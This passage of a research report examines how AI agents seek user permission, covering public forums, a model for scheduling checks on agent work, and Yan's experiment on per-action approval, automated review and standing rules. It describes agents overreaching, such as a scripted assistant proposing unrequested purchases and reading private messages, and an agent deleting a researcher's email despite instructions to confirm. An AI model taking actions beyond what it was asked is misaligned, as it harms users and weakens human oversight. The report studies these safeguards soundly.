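Participants in the discussions also thought asking would be too burdensome in some cases. They were more supportive of glasses that act on their own for people with disabilities, for example by reading text aloud to someone with poor sight, because such a user would otherwise have to grant permission constantly. Some also wanted the glasses to start recording by themselves in an emergency. In both cases, participants could picture how each interruption would affect a particular user. The general preference for being asked might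 therefore weaken if surveys described the interruptions more vividly.

Many of the objections to automatic recording were about other people, who might not want to be filmed. Asking the wearer for permission does not address those objections. Similarly, participants in the 2024 forum were more willing to let an agent help with someone's relationships if the other person knew about it. If an agent asks only its user before emailing three colleagues, the colleagues have not consented.

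The Global Dialogues sample was overwhelmingly urban, and rural participants provide a little evidence on what it missed. Before the discussion, they gave an average rating of 4.4 to glasses that ask and 2.0 to glasses that decide for themselves, compared with 6.4 and 3.9 among urban participants. They liked both kinds less, so they weren't asking for fewer interruptions. Their lower ratings for both fit the earlier suspicion that some people who choose an agent that asks would prefer no agent. The differences are tentative, though, because comparisons between individual pairs of groups were not statistically significant.

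### When a person appeals against someone else's system

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a different sort of deliberation, with no agent acting for the participants. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers algorithms that make or shape decisions about people. They talked about work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of the companies that build and use such systems.

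A permission request wouldn't help a tenant whom an algorithm has rejected, because it would go to the landlord. The tenant needs someone to review the decision afterwards and overturn it if it was wrong. As with the survey questions about hiring and parole, people's views on that kind of review aren't evidence that they want their own assistants to ask first. The Colorado group is also a weak basis for claims about the state, since a sample of 52 has a margin of error of almost 14 points.

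### Who wrote the questions?

The companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum had a stake in the answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's launch announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, lists improving "product market fit" and building trust and legitimacy with users among the forum's aims. A payments company would welcome a finding that people will let an agent handle their finances if it has a confirmation button. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than industry or the federal government to deal with AI guardrails. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly on AI that is independent of both the leading labs and national governments, though she is writing about how fast AI should advance rather than how agents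 should behave.

The organisers can reply that outsiders checked the materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of the reviewers also sat on the expert panels. This review is a safeguard against false or lopsided briefings. The results on AI glasses also suggest that the briefing did not promote the product. Meta sells AI glasses, yet participants became more opposed to glasses that record on their own, and support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%.

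Other results look more convenient for the industry. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before, with rises ranging from 1 point in South Africa to nearly 12 in Turkey. People may warm to AI as they learn about it, the format may favour optimism, or undecided people may have picked a side, as they did with the glasses. It is hard to tell which from the totals. In the glasses forum, one in five participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

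A control group can show that deliberation changed people's minds, but not that it did so fairly, because a slanted briefing and an excellent one could both change participants' views while leaving the control group's views as they were. The published comparisons are also limited. The report on the glasses forum shows that participants and controls were similar before the event, but gives the later changes for participants only. Stanford's announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum doesn't mention a control group.

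The Collective Intelligence Project, which supplied the Global Dialogues survey results, also advised the Industry-Wide Forum and helped vet the briefing. Its involvement makes the forum more independent of its sponsors, but it also means that the survey and the forum are not entirely separate evidence that people want agents to ask before acting.

The choice of proposals may matter more than the sponsorship.

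Reviewers can correct a misleading sentence in a briefing but are less likely to add a missing option. Meta lists the forum's guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both presuppose that people will use agents.

The glasses forum shows how much a result can depend on which proposals participants rate. Given three proposals, Americans preferred to start the recording themselves. If they had rated only the first two, the main finding would have been that they prefer glasses that ask to glasses that decide for themselves by almost three to one (46% to 16%). Similarly, a forum on agents that offered final approval but no spending limits, refunds or way to undo a payment would find strong support for final approval, but this would not show that people preferred it to the alternatives.

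One advantage of company involvement is that the people who commission the forum can change the product. Meta says an earlier forum played a role in adding automatic muting to its virtual worlds, and its *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes how participants' views informed its approach to chatbot memory. Meta's page on the 2025 forum lists no change to how its agents ask for approval.

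People were judging permission requests they had never had to live with. This objection applies to the surveys too, and neither outside vetting nor a control group answers it. Stanford's report on the glasses similarly notes that first-hand experience would help people grasp what the devices can do. The organisers could fix this fairly cheaply by having participants spend an hour between the two surveys booking trips and paying bills with an agent that asks before every step, and then seeing how many still want it to.

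## How much time asking costs: an experiment on when users should check

Unlike the surveys and forums, Zhou and colleagues' experiment let its 48 participants try an agent that stops for checks. Participants finished tasks faster when the agent paused at well-chosen points than when they checked only at the end, even though each check took time.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip reaches the payment page and asks for approval while the traveller is writing a report. The agent waits until the traveller notices. The traveller then leaves the report, reads the request, decides, and has to find their place again. Reading and deciding might take ten seconds, but noticing the request and getting back into the report can take much longer.

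How long an agent waits for an answer depends on where the user is. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) logged 56 waits by 16 people using agents to build web apps or generate videos. The median wait was 76 seconds, and people left the agent's browser tab during 26 of the waits. Six participants said they had to interrupt a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them.

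The agent's idle time doesn't always matter. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 survey of deployed agents, found that 66% of them may take minutes or longer to respond, largely because they do background work. If nobody needs the itinerary before the evening, an hour's delay does little harm unless the fare goes up.

Getting back to other work may take more time than any other part of answering an agent's request. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which interrupted developers took 10–15 minutes to recover when fixing bugs, and 30–60 minutes when working on architecture or security. These figures are secondhand and describe demanding work, so recovering from a request answered between two emails surely takes less time. But ten lost minutes at $30 an hour come to $5, five times the cost of asking in the earlier flight example.

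An agent could save up its requests and make several at once. *Calm Agent* (2026) points out that this interrupts people less often but can delay an urgent decision, such as whether to take the last seat on a flight.

People also interrupt themselves to look at an agent that hasn't asked for anything. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and made deliberate errors. In each eight-minute session, participants switched tasks about 12 to 13 times and spent roughly 9 to 13 seconds per switch looking at the agent. If they looked once per switch, monitoring took up between 22% and 36% of the session. People still did better with an agent, scoring 148 points with an ordinary chat interface and 115 without an agent. Requests take attention too, but requests that people can rely on may save attention overall if they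 let people stop watching.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three existing agents. The tasks were planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking video game. In four of the five tasks, participants checked the work only at the end.

Users nearly always followed the same sequence. They *confirmed* by comparing the final screen with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by reading the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They *corrected* it by telling the agent what to do differently, then waited while the agent *redid* the work from that step onward. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In one common type of error, the agent's log recorded a click on July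 4 while the calendar on screen showed July 9.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check every step either, and one would "rather do it myself." The remaining option was a few confirmation points, where the user checks partway through a multi-step task whether the work so far is correct.

Participants did not always follow this sequence. Two people who knew Overcooked well went straight to the likely trouble spots. In two of the invoice trials, participants fixed the spreadsheet themselves because that was easier than having the agent redo it. In five trials, participants failed to identify the error.

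### The model

The model places confirmation points so as to minimise the time a user can expect to spend getting the whole task done correctly. It uses these quantities:

- N is the number of steps in the task, i is the last step the user has verified, and j is the step after which the next check comes.
- p is the chance that the agent gets a step right, given that all the earlier steps were right.
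- t_confirm is the time the user takes to check whether the work up to step j is correct.
- t_diagnose is the time the user takes to inspect one step while looking for the first error.
- t_correct is the time the user takes to explain the mistake.
- t_redo is the time the agent takes to repeat one step.

Once the agent makes a mistake, the model counts everything after it as wrong until the user steps in. If all steps have the same accuracy and timings, the expected time from step i onward, with the next check after step j, is

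T(i, j) = t_confirm + p^(j − i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j at which the first error could occur. V(x) is the lowest expected time from step x onward, found by trying every possible place for the next check. V(N) is zero.

The user always spends the time in the first term. The second term covers the case where every step since the last check was right, so the agent carries on from step j. The sum covers the cases where a step was wrong. Suppose the user verified step 4, the next check comes after step 8, and the first mistake was at step 6. The user inspects steps 5 and 6 and explains the mistake, and the agent redoes steps 6, 7 and 8. Step 5 is now the last step known to be right, and the calculation continues from there. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass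 through the task, which takes the same time however often the user checks.

The method finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step. A check must follow that step, so with one step left there is nothing to choose. With two steps left, the method compares checking after each step with checking only after both, and keeps the quicker option. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start.

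In the full version, each step has its own accuracy and timings, so checks cluster where the agent is unreliable. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues gave four steps an accuracy of 75% and the rest 90% or 95%, and the best schedule had more checks among those four. The estimates can also change with the agent's record. If an agent starts with nine successes and one failure on one kind of step, its estimated accuracy is 90%. Ten more successes raise that to 95%, so the checks can be further apart.

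### A task with twelve steps

The image-editing task in the experiment had 12 steps and an assumed accuracy of 91% per step. In the paper's simulations of image editing, confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing a step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. The table applies the formula to these values. It leaves out the time to explain corrections because the expected number of corrections is the same for every schedule.

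| When the user checks | Expected time on top of the first pass | Total, with a first pass of 120 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the end | 116 seconds | 236 seconds |
| After every step | 147 seconds | 267 seconds |
| After every four steps | 80 seconds | 200 seconds |

A single check at the end is slow because the agent has only a 32% chance of getting all 12 steps right. Checking every step is slower still because the confirmations take two minutes even if the agent makes no mistakes. The backward method also puts checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 if nothing goes wrong, and saves about another second by rearranging the later checks after an error. Checking after every three or every six steps would add only a few seconds, so a designer doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

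The ranking depends heavily on how long each check takes. In the calculation, confirming a single step takes 10 seconds, but inspecting one during diagnosis takes only 3. If people could confirm a single step in less than about 5 seconds, checking every step would be faster than the four-step schedule. If every check took a minute, perhaps because the user had to come back from other work, a single check at the end would be fastest.

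### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then recruited 48 people from a university community. They used a simulated agent so that they could control its speed and where it made its error. In this within-subjects experiment, everyone did a shopping task, an image-editing task and an Overcooked task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The error was in the same place both times. A seventh trial had no error, so that participants wouldn't assume there always was one.

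With the model's checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. The Overcooked result is the least certain because its estimates vary widely and the reported test appears to cover only 41 of the 48 pairs of trials.

With more checks, people spent more time confirming but 17% less time on diagnosis, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing its work. Each confirmation was also 38% shorter, since there were fewer steps to think about. The worked example leaves out this saving because it assumes every check takes 10 seconds. If each check in the four-step schedule took 6.2 seconds instead, the schedule's extra time would fall from 80 seconds to 64.

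Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a check at the end and 2 had no preference. More than three-quarters disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. The 81% is close to the Global Dialogues figure but measures something different, because these participants were choosing between a few checks and one. It's better evidence in one respect, because they had tried both.

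The setting probably made intermediate checks look more attractive than in daily use. Participants had no other work to interrupt, and every trial in the comparison contained an error, though at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none. The waits may also have been unrealistically short. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, but six trials at the reported average would take about 25 minutes, so participants may not have sat through all the execution time included in the results.

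### Why stopping can save time

An early check is worthwhile when a mistake, such as the wrong dates in a trip plan, would spoil later steps. The next table is for the same 12-step task, assuming the agent makes at most one mistake and gets that step right on the second try.

| First wrong step | Extra time with a check at the end | Extra time with checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
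| Step 2 | 136 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Step 6 | 108 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Step 12 | 66 seconds | 62 seconds |
| None | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |

A mistake at step 2 means redoing 11 steps if the user checks only at the end, but three if the user also checks after step 4. As errors came later, the benefit of intermediate checks fell faster in the experiment than counting steps would suggest. These checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, and they added 4.5% when it came late. The overall saving of 13.54% therefore depends partly on how often the researchers placed the error near the start.

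The time saved by frequent checks also depends on how the agent repaired its mistakes. In the shopping task, the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock. When a participant marked that step as wrong, the agent redid everything after it, even though the other items in the cart shouldn't have been affected. If the agent could have replaced just that item, a check at the end would have taken much less time. The shopping task had the largest percentage saving, so some of the benefit probably came from avoiding this unnecessary rework. An agent that repairs mistakes more selectively could partly replace the need for frequent checks.

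### What the experiment didn't test

No participant had to approve every step. Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedule with other checking frequencies only in simulation, running each alternative 5,000 times with checks at random points. Checking very rarely or very often took longer, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one. But the simulation used the model's assumptions about how people check, so it can't show whether people who check every step become faster, bored or careless.

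The checks also concerned correctness rather than consent. Participants judged whether work the agent had already done matched the instructions. A permission request comes before the action, and the user may refuse even if the agent has made no mistake. The traveller might see the right flight at the right price and decide to wait until their manager approves the trip. "Redo" also doesn't fix a wrong payment or email, because repeating the step correctly doesn't remove the first one.

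The model also assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, and that a user who checks will spot any error. In the eight-person study, an agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which was hard to call a mistake. Under this scheme, a user who approves step 4 treats everything before it as sound, so if they missed a mistake made at step 3, they'll start their next search in the wrong place.

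### Checking takes longer on real work

Ten seconds per check looks too low for tasks in which errors are hard to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 people to judge answers that an agent had found on the web, and tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Reviews took an average of about 6.5 minutes with two of the summaries and 8.7 minutes with the third, including time spent thinking aloud and writing down reasons. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on the summary. Many who missed the error said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

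In a second experiment, an improved display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display.

Agents can also save time by asking fewer questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores each question an agent asks by how much attention it demands. Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. Across eight models doing customer-service tasks, a limit of one to three questions cut the attention demanded by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. The users were simulated, and confirmations required by a company's policy didn't count towards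 the limit. The result is a good reason to cut optional questions, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely skip approval for a payment.

Keeping people's attention on the agent between checks can also be mentally demanding. Pu and colleagues built a side panel that listed decisions the agent had made, without requiring a response. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without the panel. But their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

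Programmers have more experience supervising agents than most people, and many find it tiring even when agents reduce their workload. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a reduced workload but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical users said that agents lowered their cognitive load and 31% said that agents raised it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) found that coding agents reduced users' effort but not necessarily the total time.

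People's own accounts of lost time are unreliable, though. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers believed an AI coding tool had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tool was an early, interactive one, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but developers may well still misjudge the time they save or lose. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), about as many developers said that AI had increased their task switching as said it had reduced it. In activity logs, AI users returned to their programming software slightly more often each month, while non-users did so less often.

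*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, provides the closest parallel outside the laboratory to the 13.54% saving. Sessions in which people and agents shared the coding took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 lines of code that users kept, compared with 10.7 minutes when people left the coding to the agent and 7.6 when only people wrote code. This is consistent with the idea that some involvement during a session saves time. But people chose how to work and may have chosen differently for harder tasks, and the figures leave out coding they did before or after a session. None of these studies of programmers measures the time spent on permission requests alone.

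### Fewer errors, fewer checks

The accuracy figures in the experiment, from 87.5% to 93% per step, came from trial runs with agents that are now outdated. The best schedule for checking changes quickly as agents improve. This table gives the expected extra time for the same 12-step task at different levels of accuracy.

| Steps the agent gets right | Check at the end | Every six steps | Every four steps | Every step |
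| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 266 seconds | 178 seconds | 153 seconds | 189 seconds |
| 91% | 116 seconds | 84 seconds | 80 seconds | 147 seconds |
| 97% | 44 seconds | 40 seconds | 46 seconds | 129 seconds |
| 99% | 21 seconds | 27 seconds | 35 seconds | 123 seconds |

At 80% accuracy, checking every step is quicker than checking only at the end. At 97%, two checks are best, and at 99%, one check is best. Zhou and colleagues found the same trend in a 16-step task, where it was best to check after nearly every step at 70% accuracy or below and only once at 99%.

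Better agents may still need more than one check, because people may give them longer tasks. If an agent with 99% accuracy takes on a task of 120 steps, the formula gives about 909 seconds of extra time with a single check at the end, but only 214 seconds with ten checks, one after every 12 steps.

A schedule based on time also ignores what is at stake. Participants wanted more checks for important tasks such as planning a trip and fewer for buying groceries, but the model places checks where errors are likely. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the model may schedule no check before a $5,000 payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For those actions, the earlier comparison between the burden of asking and the loss it prevents is a better guide than the number of seconds saved.

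## Three ways to grant permission, compared in one experiment

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) counted how often people refuse an agent's action that they never asked for, whereas Zhou and colleagues assumed that people who check an agent's work will notice any mistake. Yan's participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised an agent under one of three permission designs. The design that let them write their own rules beforehand gave the weakest protection.

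That is surprising, because a standing rule should let users avoid both approving many actions by hand and relying on an automated reviewer whose decisions are hard to inspect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between these two. Software outside the agent can also enforce a standing rule, whereas an instruction to "confirm before acting" didn't stop the agent in Yan's opening example from deleting a researcher's email.

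### One lounge pass, three designs

Yan recruited US adults through the research platform UserTesting in August 2026 and paid each of them $10 for about 11 minutes. The 113 people who remained after exclusions followed a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email and calendar chores, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

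Under per-action approval, the assistant stopped before every action, including buying the pass, and waited for the participant to click "Allow" or "Deny". Of the 34 people in this group, 11 allowed the purchase.

In automated review, a second model approves or blocks each action in place of the user. In Yan's more limited version, the model could approve an action or pass it to the user, but couldn't block it. The model read the user's task, the preceding scene and a description of the purchase, then passed the decision to the user. Of the 44 people in this group, 17 allowed the purchase.

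The 35 people in the standing-rules group began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Going by Yan's totals, one person chose "do it automatically" for spending money, so the assistant bought the lounge pass without asking. Three chose "never", so it didn't buy the pass. The other 31 chose "ask me first" and saw the same two buttons as everyone else, and 19 of them clicked "Allow". That left 20 of the 35 with a pass.

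### What the rules blocked and what they saved

The lounge pass was typical. This table gives the averages for each group.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions that ran, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Permission requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

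After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the gap with per-action approval remains statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.009), but the gap with automated review narrowly misses significance (adjusted p = 0.068).

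None of the catch rates is impressive. Even when the assistant asked about every action, people let two-fifths of the overreach through. The assistant still completed 94.1% of the required actions under per-action approval and 96.9% under automated review. Completion was also high under standing rules, where "never" blocked only 11 of 385 required actions.

Standing rules reduced the number of requests by about 40%, mostly because five of the 18 actions, such as searching the inbox or adding a trip to the calendar, fell outside all four categories and ran automatically. Someone who chose "ask" for every category would have received only 13 requests. Participants' own choices removed about two more requests per person, so a per-action design could get most of the reduction by not asking about harmless steps.

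The time saved was smaller and less certain. People with standing rules spent an estimated 12.9 seconds less on permissions, but the confidence interval runs from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. On average, they spent about 98 seconds answering requests and the remaining 31 or so setting the rules. If they kept the same rules for a second day, they would save about 44 seconds that day compared with per-action approval. Yan expects the savings to build up this way, though a one-day study can't confirm it.

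Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable differences between the groups. Standing rules also did not match people's earlier preferences better than automated review did. A company that only asked users whether they felt in control would miss the difference in protection between these designs.

### Choosing "ask", then approving

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

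The 35 people faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 were referred to the users, who approved 133 and refused 66. Users had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for most categories, because a one-word rule can't distinguish between actions in the same category. "Spend money" covered both the ride the user had asked for and the lounge pass they hadn't, so the three people who chose "never" lost the ride. Before setting rules, participants had judged two examples from each category, one usually more intrusive than the other. In 66 cases, a participant gave different answers to the two examples, and in 53 of those they later chose "ask" for the category.

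Broad categories don't explain everything, though. The only private information the assistant tried to read was in bank transactions and private messages, and the user had asked for neither. A "never" rule would have blocked both without blocking anything the user had asked for, yet 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", though they didn't know what the assistant would try to do that day. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule.

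Software practitioners describe themselves as stricter. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 61.7% of 107 respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and only 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. They may be more aware of the risks, but they were also reporting their own habits, and Yan's participants did not always follow their stated preferences when a specific request arrived. In 56 cases, a participant who had said "never" to an example of overreach later received a request for a matching action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

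That change of mind is harder to explain than the choice of "ask". This table shows the share of people who approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Action the user hadn't requested | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
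| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The comparison in the last column is not quite fair, because under standing rules only people who chose "ask" received requests, and they may have been more open to these actions from the start. But this can't explain the overall gap in protection, which counts everyone, including the people whose "never" rules blocked the action. The whole gap comes from people who chose "ask" approving requests more often than the per-action group did. If they had approved each action at that group's rate, standing rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than per-action approval.

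Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause in such a short session, since the group with the most requests blocked the most overreach. People with standing rules don't seem to have rushed either. They spent about 9 seconds on each request, compared with about 8 under per-action approval, though the 8-second figure includes some very easy decisions. Fatigue could still matter over weeks of use.

People who had said "never" may have later said yes partly because the purchase was described differently. The examples at the start described a purchase "you didn't ask for", while the later request only proposed buying a lounge pass, so participants had to remember the original task to notice that the pass wasn't part of it. All three groups saw the same descriptions, so this difference doesn't explain why the standing-rules group approved more.

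Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so a request that got past their rules seemed acceptable. Or perhaps choosing "ask" over "never" made them see themselves as open to persuasion. The experiment wasn't designed to test either guess. Yan suggests collecting people's reasons and varying the wording and timing of requests.

### Was the overreach unwanted?

Yan classified an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not the participant would welcome it. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, and many people would be pleased if a human assistant thought of it. A user who clicks "Allow" has also authorised the action, whatever the original request was. On this view, some of the "failures" were useful suggestions that the user accepted.

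The main result holds without the phone call. When it is excluded, per-action approval blocked 68% of overreach, automated review 60% and standing rules 45%. But not every approved lounge pass is a harm. The experiment measures how well each design held the assistant to the original request, and gives less evidence about whether users were worse off. Keeping to the request matters most when the extra action is expensive, irreversible or the result of an attack.

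The money, messages and timesheet were all imaginary, so participants spent none of their own money if they bought the lounge pass. With their own bank account at stake, people might refuse more often, or choose "never" more often in the first place. They might also learn from real losses to write better rules, which they had no chance to do in a single simulated day.

Besides writing their own rules, the standing-rules group had an extra setup step, received fewer requests than the per-action group, and saw five actions run automatically. The experiment can therefore show that the design as a whole blocked less overreach, but not which part was responsible. To isolate the effect of writing rules, researchers could assign the same rules to a second group and compare how the two groups answer identical requests.

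Yan assigned the early participants to groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was too small. Among the original participants, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was similar, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), though only 16 of them had standing rules.

The automated reviewer's test was even smaller, with one decision on each of 18 scripted actions, which Yan reused for all 44 people. The reviewer let eight required actions run and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. It had no option to refuse, but if it had refused those ten, it would have blocked all the overreach and also three required actions, including the airport ride. Overreach got through in this group because users approved actions the reviewer had referred to them. This small, scripted test reveals little about how often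 automated review goes wrong in a deployed product such as Claude Code.

Standing rules might do worse in a real product, because software would have to work out which rule covers each action. In the experiment, Yan set the categories beforehand. Yan also built a system in which a language model reads descriptions of an agent's tools, which are operations such as sending an email or deleting a file. In a test that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and stopped 4% of the tools it shouldn't have. When the system passed uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Judging by the experiment, users would approve many of the cases passed to them.

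### Learning the rule from past decisions

If people won't commit to a rule, software could try to infer one from what they have already allowed and refused. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built such a system for decisions about sharing personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 scenarios, such as booking a flight or retrieving tax details, and decided which data the assistant could share. For each piece of data, they could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for this time only, in which case the assistant would ask again next time.

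The system combines two methods. A language model predicts a person's next decision from their earlier decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program finds people who made similar choices and uses their answers to guide the prediction. To test the system, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the scenarios and had it predict the answers from the rest.

The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. People had agreed to share in 69.3% of the test cases, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right that often. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting yes. Seeing their decisions in one to four scenarios raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

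The system's errors matter more than its average accuracy, because it allowed 15.2% of the sharing that people had said they would never permit. When Wu and colleagues kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, so an agent using that threshold would still have to ask about the rest.

Accuracy also varied widely by user and by type of data. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users the system predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For payment details it was only 59.1%, and the errors were usually refusals to share data that the user would have allowed. Those errors are safer than sharing data against the user's wishes, but a travel assistant that keeps withholding the card number can't pay for bookings.

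The bigger problem is that the researchers trained and scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out the roughly 55% of answers in which people wanted to be asked again next time. Accuracy can't be measured when a person hasn't formed a standing preference, so the figures apply only to cases in which people had made up their minds. Yan's participants, by contrast, chose "ask" for 81% of their rules.

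Learning from one-off approvals wouldn't necessarily solve this. People in Yan's standing-rules group approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about, so a system learning from those approvals might conclude that they wanted the assistant to read private messages without asking. Wu and colleagues' participants also shared data about 38% of the time when both they and the researchers had judged it unnecessary for the task.

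Personal characteristics are a poor substitute for past decisions. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, gave nine language models information about 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including Wu and colleagues', and asked the models to predict how each person would answer questions about sharing data. Given a person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, the best model matched 40.4% of answers, about four points more than without any information about the person. The score isn't comparable with 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. But the small gain suggests that an agent can't learn much about what someone will permit from a questionnaire about how much they value privacy.

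*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, 2025) found that a language model reasoned unreliably when it was only shown a user's earlier decisions. To make the inference from those decisions more transparent, the paper proposes checking whether an earlier decision logically implies the same answer to the new request. For example, permission to give an airline a full passport scan might imply permission to give it the passport number, but not permission to give the scan to a hotel. On requests where the user would approve sharing, this check reduced the error measure by 40.6% compared with showing the model the decisions alone.

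*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's past interactions when to check in. The agent keeps firm limits separate from this learned guidance, which is useful because repeated careless approvals shouldn't weaken a firm limit. When it asks, it briefly explains why and how the request relates to earlier ones.

Another option is for the agent to propose a rule and let the user confirm it. For example, Yan suggests that if someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the agent could offer to allow messages to that recipient while still asking about new ones. Such a rule is narrow enough for the user to know what they are agreeing to, which wasn't true of "send or publish information". It can still be too broad. Yan cites a test of a similar assistant, Janus, with simulated users, in which rules drawn from one decision didn't always fit later cases.

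## Claude Code's move from approving each action to automated review

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has tested automated review on a far larger scale than Yan's 18 scripted decisions. In 2026, Anthropic offered it as a preview and, less than five months later, made it the default for most individual and team users. It justified the change with usage data and an experiment on 1,053 testers. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands when asked, but the evidence that automated review prevents more harm in ordinary use is weaker.

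### The change of default

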